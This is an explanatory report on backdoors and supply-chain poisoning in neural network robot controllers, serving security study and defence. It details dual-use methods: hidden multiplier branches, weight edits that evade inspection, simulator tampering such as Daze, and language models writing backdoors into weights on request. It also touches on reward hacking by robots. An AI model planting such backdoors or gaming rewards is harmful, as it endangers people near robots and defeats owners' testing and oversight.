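# Training-pipeline and supply-chain risks for neural network controllers in robots

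## How a robot controller is trained and who has to be trusted

A neural network controller turns a robot's measurements and goal into motor commands. Such controllers steer warehouse vehicles and delivery robots and move robot arms. Training produces the rule that links measurements to commands, using recorded examples or trial and error, so nobody writes it by hand. The rule is stored in the network's weights, a long list of numbers that no engineer can read like a program.

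Few robot owners make everything that goes into that training. They buy recordings, download partly trained models, use other people's simulated objects and rent computers. Any of these suppliers could teach the controller a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an object in view, a word in an instruction or a place the robot drives to. Many paper titles call a backdoor a "Trojan".

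So far the evidence comes from researchers attacking their own systems. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in real use. Researchers also found no coordinated attack when they ran the programme's detectors on public model collections. Some of those detectors work much less well on large models, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

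### Why a wrong command differs from a wrong label

A robot controller works in a loop, so an error affects its later inputs, whereas an image classifier that labels a cat as a dog has no effect on the next photograph. At step *t* the robot is in some state *x*ₜ (its position, speed and joint angles). The policy π, the rule by which the robot chooses its next action, picks a command *u*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ). Physics then determines the next state, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ), and the policy chooses again from there.

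*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) simulates about the simplest useful case. Five times a second, the network takes five numbers (a wheeled robot's position and heading, and the position of its target) and returns two wheel speeds. If one pair of speeds is slightly off, the robot is in the wrong position a fifth of a second later, and the network computes the next pair from that position.

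Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions of a person or another controller. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual problem, in which a small error carries the robot into a state that the recordings hardly cover, where the policy is less accurate and makes a bigger error.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learned copy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the effect of any nudge to the system dies away quickly and the expert is smooth and predictable. For some such systems, any smooth, deterministic copy makes errors in operation that are at least *e*^(*cH*) times the best achievable error on the expert's recordings, where *H* is the number of steps and *c* is a positive constant. On one deliberately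 hard example, sending no command at all ended up closer to the expert's path than every learned policy did. This is a worst case, and policies do better when they commit to several actions at a time or are trained on demonstrations with enough spread.

A good score on recorded data proves little about a controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends runs of the full task for this reason. The feedback loop also helps an attacker who wants a crash, since a modest push at the right moment can grow by itself. The moment matters because the effect of a command depends on where the robot is. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, point out that "move forward" is harmless in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A check that looks only at the command cannot tell these situations apart.

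### From the first recording to the running robot

Suppose a laboratory wants a robot arm that picks up glass beakers. It first needs training data, which usually comes from teleoperation, where a person steers the arm remotely while a computer records the images and movements. Collecting this data is slow and expensive, so the laboratory buys recordings from a specialist firm or downloads a shared collection. Whoever supplies the recordings could slip in a few in which the arm does something dangerous.

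An inspector who watches the videos might catch that. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is harder to spot. Many developers now feed recordings into a world model, a network that generates extra training material by predicting what a scene will look like next. In the paper's threat model, the supplier delivers recordings that look safe and would train a safe policy if the laboratory used them directly. The supplier alters only the video frames, too faintly to see, so that the world model later produces bad training material. The attack put a working backdoor into a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward. For vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions, the paper offers only a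 proof of concept. The attack also assumes full access to the victim's world model. An attacker may well have this access, because world models cost so much to train that most laboratories will probably use a public one.

Next the arm practises in a simulator. The outside parties at this stage are the simulator's makers and the strangers who upload objects for it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, counted 3,358 objects in one simulator's public library and found that 2,268 came from third-party accounts and had been downloaded more than 4.29 million times in total. Each object has one shape for display and another, cruder one for calculating contact. An uploader can alter only the contact shape, so that the object looks right but the arm learns to grip a shape the real object does not have. When Xu and colleagues did this with three household objects, the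 policies did well in the simulator, but success on a real arm fell by 62 percentage points on average. This is poisoning without a trigger, since the policy fails whenever it meets the real object.

The laboratory can download a pretrained VLA instead of starting from scratch, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small dataset of beakers. The publisher of that model chose every weight in it. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security and privacy, reports that attacks on the model itself often succeed and are hard to notice, but typically require control over the training process. That control is hard for an outsider to get, but a supplier of pretrained models already has it.

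Training on rented computers also exposes the data, the training program and the finished weights to the cloud company, its staff and anyone who breaks in. Reese and colleagues collect some real incidents, though none involves a backdoor. The security firm Wiz gained access to customers' private AI files on a platform run by the software company SAP, and Chinese media accused an intern at ByteDance of sabotaging model training by altering code.

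What comes out of training is a model file, and the file has to travel. The operator of the repository that stores it could swap it for another. So could an impostor, since researchers have shown that a tampered model uploaded under a nearly identical name can pass for the real one. (A file can also carry ordinary malicious code, which is a different problem.)

The arm's own chip often cannot run the file as it is, so conversion software rewrites it, typically by rounding the weights to fewer digits and rearranging the calculations. This software comes from the chip maker or from volunteers who maintain an open-source library, and either could change what the network computes after the laboratory has finished testing it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six capabilities that an attacker of machine learning might have, including control of source code, which covers third-party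 libraries.

Finally, the manufacturer sends updates to robots already in use. Anyone who controls the update channel can replace the controller with one the laboratory never tested. The attacker that Younesi and colleagues describe may attack through this channel, or through the supply chain after training, and needs neither access to the training data nor any part in the training.

### BadNets and the acceptance test

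The idea that a supplier might sell a booby-trapped network dates from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which treated it as a risk of outsourced training. Training a large network took weeks on many processors, so customers paid somebody else to do it. *BadNets* sets out a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change and what the attacker wants. The customer specifies the network's structure and sends the training images, and the trainer returns the weights. Because the customer does not fully trust the trainer, the customer tests the network on images the trainer never sees and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target *a\**. The trainer cannot alter the structure but may do anything else, and wants a network that passes the test but misreads any image containing a trigger the trainer has chosen.

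They built such networks to classify American traffic signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and it was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Clean performance measures how well the model does its proper task when no trigger is present, and attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker intended.

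| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

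The network backdoored with the flower trigger has higher average accuracy than the network without a backdoor, so a customer comparing their test scores would choose the backdoored one. The high score is expected, because the attacker trains the network to give correct answers on ordinary pictures and the planted answer on pictures containing the trigger. The acceptance test contains only ordinary pictures, so it measures exactly the accuracy the attacker has worked to preserve. It hardly matters that the attacker hasn't seen the customer's test images, because they are the same kind of picture as the training images.

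The speed-limit column shows some loss of accuracy, including a twelve-point drop for the bomb. A customer who compared the networks class by class might have become suspicious, but the comparison requires an untampered network. A customer who has outsourced the training usually has, at best, a simpler model trained in-house.

Gu and colleagues then tested the other common way of saving money, downloading a finished network and retraining it. They took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images, again slightly above the 72.7% of an equivalent network without the backdoor, and fell to 61.6% when the trigger appeared. Strengthening the backdoor lowered accuracy with the trigger to 45.1%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%.

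The same logic applies to robots, with reward in place of accuracy. Rathbun and colleagues define a successful backdoor by two conditions. When the trigger is in view, the policy must pursue the attacker's aim. Everywhere else, the attacker tries to keep |*V*(π⁺) − *V*(π)| as small as possible, where π⁺ is the backdoored policy, π is an honest one and *V* is the total reward each can expect to collect. An acceptance test for a robot estimates *V*, so meeting the second condition amounts to passing the test. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that good performance on clean tasks does not establish that a model is trustworthy.

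Attack success rates for robots also need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues warn against counting a malicious instruction as a successful attack whenever the model complies. The arm may be unable to reach the target, or a collision limit may stop it, so a rate based only on the model's output will overstate the physical danger. Rates from different threat models are also not directly comparable. The trainer in *BadNets* controls all of training, while the attacker Xu and colleagues describe has only an ordinary user account and knows neither the victim's policy nor the exact task.

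### Other ways for a controller to go wrong

An adversarial input attacks a model whose training nobody has interfered with. The attacker looks for a pattern that happens to cause an error in the finished network and puts it in front of the camera. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and makes the network respond to it, so the pattern can be as ordinary as a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial inputs to bugs. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed, because networks are supposed to detect properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently.

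NIST distinguishes adversarial inputs from backdoors by the access each requires. Adversarial inputs require control over the model's inputs during use, whereas a backdoor planted through training data requires control over that data and, later, enough control to present the trigger. The second requirement is weaker for robots. In the study by Younesi and colleagues, the trigger is a patch of floor by the charging station. The robot drives there by itself, so the attacker never touches the robot or its sensors during the attack.

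A conventional break-in can do the same physical damage as a backdoored controller. Younesi and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker could achieve the same result with an ordinary line of code that stops the wheels at a certain spot. An auditor could find that line by reading the code, but could not find a backdoor in a trained network that way. An intruder can also combine the two attacks by using a stolen password for the update server to install a backdoored controller. Securing the server afterwards does not fix the robots that have already downloaded the controller.

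Training can also go wrong without an attacker. Gong and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a robot learns to trigger the success detector without doing the job, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. They illustrate goal misgeneralisation with the video game CoinRun, in which an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the far end just as skilfully and ignored the coin.

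From outside, an accidental flaw can look much like a backdoor: the robot behaves normally in every test, then fails under a condition nobody tried. Some accidental flaws even respond to something like a trigger. Liu and colleagues separate the cases by cause. If a robot overlooks an obstacle by itself, that is a safety failure, and if somebody arranged for it to overlook the obstacle, that is a security failure, even when the damage is the same. The cause also matters to testers. Training leaves accidental flaws in no planned place, so wider testing has a fair chance of finding one. It is less likely to find a backdoor, because the attacker picks the triggering condition with the tests in mind.

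## A hidden network in a wheeled robot's controller

Younesi and colleagues simulated a robot that drives on two wheels and has no camera that an attacker could fool. Its network has only five inputs, so a reader can trace the backdoor's effect on the wheels and calculate by hand how hard the backdoor would be to find.

### One number that scales both wheels

Engineers usually drive such a robot with a classical controller, a short set of equations that turns the positions of the robot and its target into two wheel speeds. Younesi and colleagues trained a network by behavioural cloning to copy a controller of this kind. The network's tracking error was 57.84, about 5.5% higher than the original's 54.82. Anyone who buys a learned controller accepts a similar gap, so small oddities in its behaviour can go unnoticed.

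The equations of motion for a two-wheeled robot are standard. Let *X* and *Y* be its position, θ its heading, ω₁ and ω₂ the turning speeds of the right and left wheels, *r* the radius of the wheels and *D* the distance between them. The forward speed is *v* = *r*(ω₁ + ω₂)/2 and the rate of turn is *w* = *r*(ω₁ − ω₂)/*D*. After a short time step *T*, here a fifth of a second, the new position and heading are approximately

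*X*′ = *X* + *T* *v* cos θ

*Y*′ = *Y* + *T* *v* sin θ

θ′ = θ + *T* *w*

Equal wheel speeds move the robot straight ahead, and unequal ones take it round a curve.

The attacker places a smaller network beside the copied controller. It takes the same position, heading and target and returns a single number, *m*. The wheels then receive

(ω₁, ω₂) = *m* · π(*X*, *Y*, θ, target)

where π is the copied controller with all its weights untouched. When *m* = 1, the wheels get exactly the command that π computed. When *m* = 0, both wheels stop. When *m* = 10, both turn ten times as fast as they should.

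Since *m* multiplies both wheel speeds, *v* and *w* change by the same factor and the radius of the curve, *v*/*w*, stays the same. At *m* = 10 the robot follows the right curve but goes ten times as far along it before the controller computes the next correction. The robot can therefore overshoot its target, as an invented one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the robot normally closes 30% of the remaining distance *e* at each step, so that with the multiplier the new distance is *e*′ = (1 − 0.3*m*)*e*. From 8 cm away, *m* = 1 brings it to 5.6 cm. With *m* = 0 it stays at 8 cm permanently, because its position never changes and the hidden network keeps returning 0. With *m* = 10 it moves to 16 cm beyond the target. If *m* falls back to 1 whenever the robot is more than 10 cm away, the robot returns to within 10 cm and overshoots again, indefinitely.

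### The two simulated attacks

The charging station is at (350, 350) on a map measured in centimetres, and the trigger is a 20 by 20 cm square around it.

In the stopping attack, *m* drops to 0 inside the square, which is meant to look like an ordinary breakdown. The simulated robot followed a long, smooth path, entered the square and stopped at (342, 346), about 9 cm short of the station. In the speeding attack, *m* jumped to 10 at the end of the path and the wheel speeds rose sharply. Younesi and colleagues expect this to cause collisions and damage. They tested the attacks only in simulation, though, and real motors have a top speed, so a physical robot's speed might increase by much less than tenfold.

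Because *m* can take any value in a range, they measured the attack by average deviation instead of attack success rate. This is the distance between *m* and 1, divided by the width of the range and averaged over all time steps. It is 0 if *m* stayed at 1 throughout, and 1 if *m* stayed at the far end of the range.

| Attack | Score inside the square | Score outside | Average *m* inside | Average distance of *m* from 1 outside |
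|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping (*m* = 0) | 0.901 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Speeding (*m* = 10) | 0.925 | 0.034 | 9.3 | 0.31 |

The averages of *m* are converted from the scores, assuming ranges of 0 to 1 for stopping and 1 to 10 for speeding. The speeding attack disturbs normal driving more than its score of 0.034 suggests. On a range nine units wide, that score is equivalent to wheels running 31% too fast for the whole journey. Younesi and colleagues' plot shows *m* staying near 1 until the robot reaches the square, so the excess probably falls in a few steps just outside the edge, where a smooth function has to start rising before it can reach 10. Anyone who logged the wheel commands and compared them with the classical controller's would have a fair chance of noticing the excess.

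### How many tests it takes to hit the square

Suppose the robot works on a floor of 4 by 4 metres and a tester checks the controller's command at random positions. The square covers 0.04 square metres of the floor's 16, or 0.25%. The chance that 1,000 random positions all miss it is 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, about 8%, so even this crude method would probably sample the square at least once.

The hidden network also receives the heading and the target, however, so an attacker could make the trigger much narrower. Say that the robot must also point within a particular 10-degree window and must be on its way to a target inside a particular 20 cm square. The chance that one random test meets all these conditions is

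*p* = 0.0025 × (10/360) × 0.0025 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in 5.8 million. A million random tests then find the trigger with a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)¹ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰, which is only about 16%. To have a 95% chance, the tester needs some 17 million.

How long 17 million tests take depends on the kind of test. If each test is a complete half-minute drive, they take 16 years. If the tester only feeds the network five numbers and checks its two outputs, an ordinary computer can finish in minutes because the network is so small. The tester then needs a way to recognise wrong outputs, and comparing them with those of the classical controller that the network copies would work well.

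Evenly spaced tests find triggers more reliably than random ones. In a grid of positions 20 cm apart, at least one must fall within a 20 cm square, so 400 positions are certain to find the trigger that Younesi and colleagues used. For the narrower trigger, 5.76 million evenly spaced combinations of position, heading and target are certain to find it. This works only if the spacing between tests is no larger than the trigger's width in each input. Halving that width in all five inputs multiplies the number of tests needed by 2⁵, or 32, which is a good reason to want a proof that covers every possible input.

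This arithmetic matters little for the published trigger, because a single docking test would expose it. The robot would stop 9 cm short of the charging station, or lurch. People generally test robots on the tasks they are meant to do, including charging, rather than at random positions. A spot that the robot visits often enough to be useful to an attacker is therefore also one that a tester is likely to try.

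An attacker can get around the docking test. Updates arrive after the acceptance tests, so the owner would have to repeat the docking test after each one. The trigger is also tied to a pair of coordinates, not to the charging station itself, so if the station in the supplier's test hall is somewhere else on the map, the robot will dock there perfectly. This also means that the attacker has to know the customer's floor plan, and if someone moves the station, the trigger will be left on an empty patch of floor.

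### The extra branch in the model file

Younesi and colleagues describe their triggers as stealthy. The scores largely support that claim for the robot's behaviour away from the charging station. The claim fits the model file less well, because the attacker inserts the hidden network as an additional part after training.

A layer with *a* inputs and *b* neurons has *ab* weights and *b* biases, which are constants that the neurons add to their sums. From the layer sizes that Younesi and colleagues list, the copied controller has about 100,100 parameters and the hidden network about 4,600. The tampered model is therefore 4.6% larger than one without the hidden network, and it has a second chain of layers that runs from the inputs to a multiplication just before the output.

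Younesi and colleagues build on an older attack on image classifiers. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, added a module of 32 neurons to a finished network without changing any of its weights. In simplified form, the combined output is

*y* = *g*(*x*)*h*(*x*) + *f*(*x*)(1 − *h*(*x*))

where *f* is the original network, *g* supplies the attacker's answer and *h* is a switch that goes from 0 to 1 when the trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern in a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. The attack succeeded every time and left ordinary accuracy unchanged, and the detection methods of the day, which did not examine the structure, failed to find it. The module had only 0.01% as many parameters as VGG16, a widely used image network. The proportion is far larger in the robot because a controller with five inputs is tiny to begin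 with. The robot's hidden network also has an easier job than Tang and colleagues' module, since it needs no answer of its own and only scales the one that the honest controller gives.

Reese and colleagues left structural changes out of their programme because they consider them comparatively easy to find. Most models follow well-known published designs, so a buyer can check the network's definition on delivery and ask the seller to justify any departure. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) describe an inspection in which the inspector exports the model to a format that lists every operation, then compares the list with the intended design. This reveals additional gating layers, shortcuts from input to output and unfamiliar operations. The check is quick and needs no training data. The parameter count alone would reveal the wheeled robot's hidden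 network.

Inspection requires an intended design for comparison. A five-input wheel controller has no well-known published version, so the buyer needs a specification written before delivery. Without one, the supplier could call the second branch a speed governor, since it is sensible for a robot to slow down near a charging station. Even without a reference controller, the inspector can compute the branch's single output, *m*, separately over the whole floor and look for places where it differs from 1.

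People who read model code without such help often miss backdoors. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, gave 14 machine-learning practitioners the definition files of two large models that process images and text. Each model had a clean file and a backdoored one, in which the backdoor took up 1 to 1.5% of the code. In the first 15 minutes nobody raised a security concern, and most participants preferred the backdoored file for each model (8 of 14 and 10 of 14). The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One person found it, in one of the two models, and several others flagged harmless code.

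Fourteen people is a small sample, and these files are much longer than the definition of a wheel controller, whose layers would fit on half a page. Still, the participants had a clean version in front of them all along, but did not know which one it was. Software that compares a delivered file with a trusted original would list the inserted lines at once, so the study is better evidence against reading code than against structural inspection.

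Automated inspection can also flag harmless structures. Childress and colleagues describe a commercial scanner that examined 4.47 million model versions in a public repository and raised 352,000 warnings, including some for structures that resemble backdoors. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger one of those structures. Childress and colleagues also warn that inspection often misses logic that an attacker has spread over many layers, and parts that conversion software adds after the inspection.

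Once someone has found the robot's hidden network, the owner can easily remove it by deleting the branch and fixing *m* at 1. This leaves the copied controller, whose weights the attacker never changed. Retraining is less reliable. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which a backdoor built into a network's structure still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers reset every weight and retrained the network on clean data. A full reset would disable the robot's backdoor, because it would erase the 4,600 trained numbers that store the trigger. But retraining only the main controller would leave the hidden network unchanged.

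### Changing only the weights

An attacker can also do without the extra branch. The product *m* · π is a rule that turns five numbers into two wheel speeds, and a network with enough neurons can approximate practically any such rule. In principle, one ordinary network could therefore behave like the controller and the hidden network together. It would have the same layers, operations and number of parameters as an untampered controller, so inspecting its structure would not reveal the attack. Only the weights would differ, and an inspector has no list of correct weights to compare them with, because training usually starts from random numbers and two untampered runs on the same data end with different weights.

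Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can make such changes directly, without poisoned data or retraining. A trained network contains many neurons that contribute little to its answers, and some of them respond to odd patterns. The attacker strengthens the connections that lead from the trigger through some of these neurons to the chosen answer. On ordinary inputs, this path stays almost inactive. Across four image datasets and four network designs, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The attacker needed only 50 to 250 sample images. Hong and colleagues also kept each altered weight within the normal range for its layer, and found it hard to tell the altered networks from unaltered ones by the distribution of their weights.

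Planting a backdoor this way used to take some expertise. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could do it when given a network's weights and a written request. The language models had no task data and could neither run the network nor calculate how its output depended on each weight. One of the three targets, a classifier of handwritten digits with about 235,000 parameters, was the closest in size to the robot's controller. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed six of those parameters. Afterwards the classifier labelled every test image with a small white patch in the corner as a zero, and its accuracy on ordinary images was still 94.99%. Four other language models also succeeded on this target, but changed between 913 and 8,475 parameters. Only Astra succeeded on a small language model that sorts news articles. Wang and colleagues evaluated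 only the edited networks they had, so their results do not show how often a new request would work.

Changing six numbers may not be enough to corrupt the wheel controller. The corner of a digit image is nearly always black, so the weights attached to those pixels normally have no effect, and an attacker can change them without making the classifier less accurate. The controller has five inputs, and all of them always affect its output. A classifier's label also stays the same until one score overtakes another, whereas a wheel speed shifts a little with almost any change to the weights. A backdoor made only of weights would probably reduce the controller's accuracy more than a classifier's. This is a guess, because Hong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers.

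Controller size also affects detection. Reese and colleagues report that statistics computed from the weights, such as their average and spread, tend to reveal backdoors better in small models, which have fewer weights to spread a change across. They add that a network that is oversized for a simple task has plenty of weights for this. This controller's 100,100 parameters are generous for turning five numbers into two. The method also learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by using collections of both, which a company that has bought one custom controller doesn't have.

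A buyer who holds a trusted copy of the original weights can find any edit, even one of six numbers, by comparing the two files. If the supplier tampers with the network before the first delivery, the buyer has no such copy. Hong and colleagues doubt that a general detector is possible in that case. They compare the task to finding every malicious fragment in a compiled program, and expect attackers to adapt to any detector that becomes known. This is an argument by analogy, and they accept that for any particular backdoored network some method of detection exists. The argument is most persuasive for networks with thousands of inputs, where testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible input combinations. With only five inputs, a tester can still run the evenly spaced search, which works equally well whether the attacker added a branch or changed the weights because it compares commands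 and doesn't examine the network's structure.

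## Robots trained in a tampered simulator

The network that Younesi and colleagues attacked had learned by copying an existing controller, so its owner could compare the two. Many robot tasks have no such controller. For example, it is hard to write equations for crossing a junction among other vehicles, so engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error. This takes millions of steps and many crashes, so it usually happens in a simulator, and few owners write their own simulator.

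### States, actions and rewards

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot to wait at a junction until another robot had gone, then cross. The policy receives the robot's state as a stack of depth images, and each action is a pair of wheel speeds between −1 and 1. The simulator then calculates the next state, and this change of state is called a transition.

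After each transition, the owner's program gives the robot a reward. The robot gains 200 points for reaching the far side and a few more for progress on the way. It loses 100 for a collision, and 5 for every step it spends in the junction before the other robot has crossed. Training looks for the policy with the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

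The discount γ is slightly below 1. With a common choice of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy.

The robot learns only from the returns that followed its own actions, not from examples of correct actions, so an attacker who can raise the return for one action can teach the robot to take it.

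### Attacks that change the reward

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first attacks that tamper directly with the training environment, in this case for agents that play Atari video games. In a small share of training steps, the attacker adds a patch to the picture and overwrites the reward with +1 if the agent takes the attacker's target action and −1 if it does anything else. Altering as little as 0.025% of the training data was enough for the attack to work. The attacker has to make these changes while the game is running, and in a stronger version also changes the agent's actions.

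Fixed rewards do not work on every task, as Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved with two small counterexamples. Let the attacker pay +*c* for obeying the trigger and −*c* for ignoring it. In the first counterexample, the target action ends the episode, while the alternative lets the agent carry on and earn *c* at every later step. Obeying brings *c* in total. Ignoring the trigger brings

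−*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = −*c* + *c*γ/(1 − γ)

which is more than *c* whenever γ is above 2/3. (The paper puts the threshold at 1/2, apparently because its sum leaves the first of the later rewards undiscounted.) At γ = 0.99, ignoring the trigger brings 98*c*, so a well-trained agent ignores it. Raising *c* is no general remedy, because for every *c* there is some task that pays just as well.

In the second counterexample, the agent obeys the trigger, but its ordinary behaviour gets worse. Two routes lead to a goal worth *c*, one of them a step longer than the other. The trigger appears in a fraction β of steps, and the agent can earn *c* each time by obeying it. The longer route gives the agent one more chance to earn this bonus, which outweighs the delay if β + γ > 1, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the agent therefore takes the longer route once the trigger appears in more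 than 1% of steps.

The SleeperNets attack avoids both problems by adjusting the false rewards to the situation. It cancels out the reward the agent could expect after a triggered step, so the agent's return from that step depends only on whether it takes the attacker's chosen action. It also corrects the reward of the step before, so the agent gains nothing by seeking out the trigger. To estimate these amounts, the attacker needs to see how each episode ended, and so must have access inside the training machine to read each finished episode and rewrite its states and rewards before the policy learns from it.

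Rathbun, Amato and Oprea tested the attack on six simulated tasks, including motorway merging, a robot car and Bitcoin trading. Averaged over three training runs, it succeeded 100% of the time on all six, and the agents' clean returns were at least 96.5% of those of an agent trained without the attack. The success rate of a version of TrojDRL that doesn't change the agent's actions ranged from 57.2% on motorway merging to 99.8% on the game Breakout. In a car-racing game, its success rate was 73.0%, but the agent's clean return fell to 26.6% of normal, a drop any owner would notice.

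A reward normally follows a known formula, so in both attacks an owner who recalculates it from the logs can catch the changes. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea concede that the changes in their attack can grow large enough to stand out. Both attacks also require an intruder who can rewrite the memory of a training machine, and that intruder could probably just replace the finished policy. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fox in the Henhouse* that this kind of access would make a backdoor attack unnecessary.

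### An attack that never touches the reward

The publisher of a simulator has much less access. Common robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the owner's program calculates the reward. The publisher cannot see or change that reward and does not know which task the owner will choose. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues designed an attack called Daze for a publisher with these limits.

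Xu and colleagues altered the shapes of simulated objects. Daze leaves shapes and physics accurate but breaks the link between the action the policy chooses and the action the simulator executes. Occasionally, the simulator puts the trigger into the robot's view. If the policy responds with the target action, the simulator discards that action and continues as though the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, the simulator ignores the policy's commands for a while and moves the robot at random. The robot swerves and may crash, and the owner's untampered program records the lost points.

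Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot at the junction can expect 230 points if it keeps control and 150 after a spell of random driving. The attacker's target action is full speed ahead. With the trigger in view, full speed is worth 230 points and every other action, including braking, is worth 150, so the policy learns to choose full speed. It never learns that full speed is dangerous at that spot, because the simulator never carried out the command, whereas the real robot will.

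Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the return a policy can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Obeying the trigger yields an expected return of *V*(*s*), the same as if the trigger were absent. Ignoring it yields at most the average of *Q*(*s*, *a*′) over random actions *a*′. The best action in any state is at least as good as the average action, so a policy that acts well never does worse by obeying, and it does strictly better unless all actions are equally good.

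Rathbun, Lin and colleagues turned this argument into two theorems. The first is that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger is present. The second is that any such policy is also optimal in the untampered simulator when the trigger is absent. The second follows almost directly from the first, since a policy that always takes the target action when triggered never sets off the random driving, and its task is otherwise the same as in the untampered simulator. An owner who trains longer or uses a better algorithm should therefore get a better robot with a more reliable backdoor.

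Both theorems assume that acting at random is never part of the best policy. This is plausible for robots, because a legged machine that moves its joints at random falls over. The assumption fails when a robot chooses between two equally long routes, since choosing at random does not reduce its reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in such cases if the robot can go on to reach a state where acting at random would reduce its reward. The theorems also require a trigger that never occurs in the ordinary task. They apply to optimal policies, which real training only approaches, so experiments are needed to show how well the attack works in practice.

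### Success rates in simulation

Three of the test tasks are standard in MuJoCo: a two-legged runner (Half Cheetah), a one-legged figure (Hopper) and a simple arm (Reacher). The other two are the junction and a waiter task, in which a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. A response counted as a success if every part of the command was within 0.2 of the target action, on a scale from −1 to 1. The results are averages over five training runs.

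| Task | Daze, success | TrojDRL, success | SleeperNets, success | Daze, clean return | Honest clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Junction | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

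The clean returns are close to the honest ones. The largest loss is 11%, on the waiter task, and individual training runs differ by more than that, so an owner who trained only once would have no reason to suspect tampering. On the junction task, SleeperNets succeeded more often than Daze, but its average clean return fell to 158.6 and varied so much that some of its training runs probably failed outright.

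These results understate how well the older attacks work. They were designed for tasks with a short list of possible actions, and Rathbun, Lin and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous commands with a simple change to the reward formula. On four Atari games, which required no adaptation, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time, Daze 97.6% to 99.9%, and TrojDRL 88.2% to 98.6%. It is fairer to conclude that Daze does about as well as attacks that need far more access.

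The figure of 1% also understates how much Daze changes, because it leaves out the steps of random movement. These made up another 0.3% of training on Hopper, 2.0% on Half Cheetah and 2.3% at the junction. The attack is sensitive to the length of the punishment, and the mildest version succeeded only 25% to 40% of the time on Hopper. However, it does not depend on one training method. With another algorithm, TD3, success on the three MuJoCo tasks rose to between 99.5% and 100%, which fits the idea that the algorithm itself produces the behavior the attacker wants.

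In the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was an extra number added to the end of the robot's measurements for that purpose alone. No real robot has such an input. Those three results show that the punishment teaches the target action, but they don't show whether a physical object could set it off.

### Foam crosses and real robots

The junction and waiter tasks used a more realistic trigger, a small plus-shaped object in front of the depth camera. Their success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% also come from simulation, although the paper's table lists both tasks as real-world environments.

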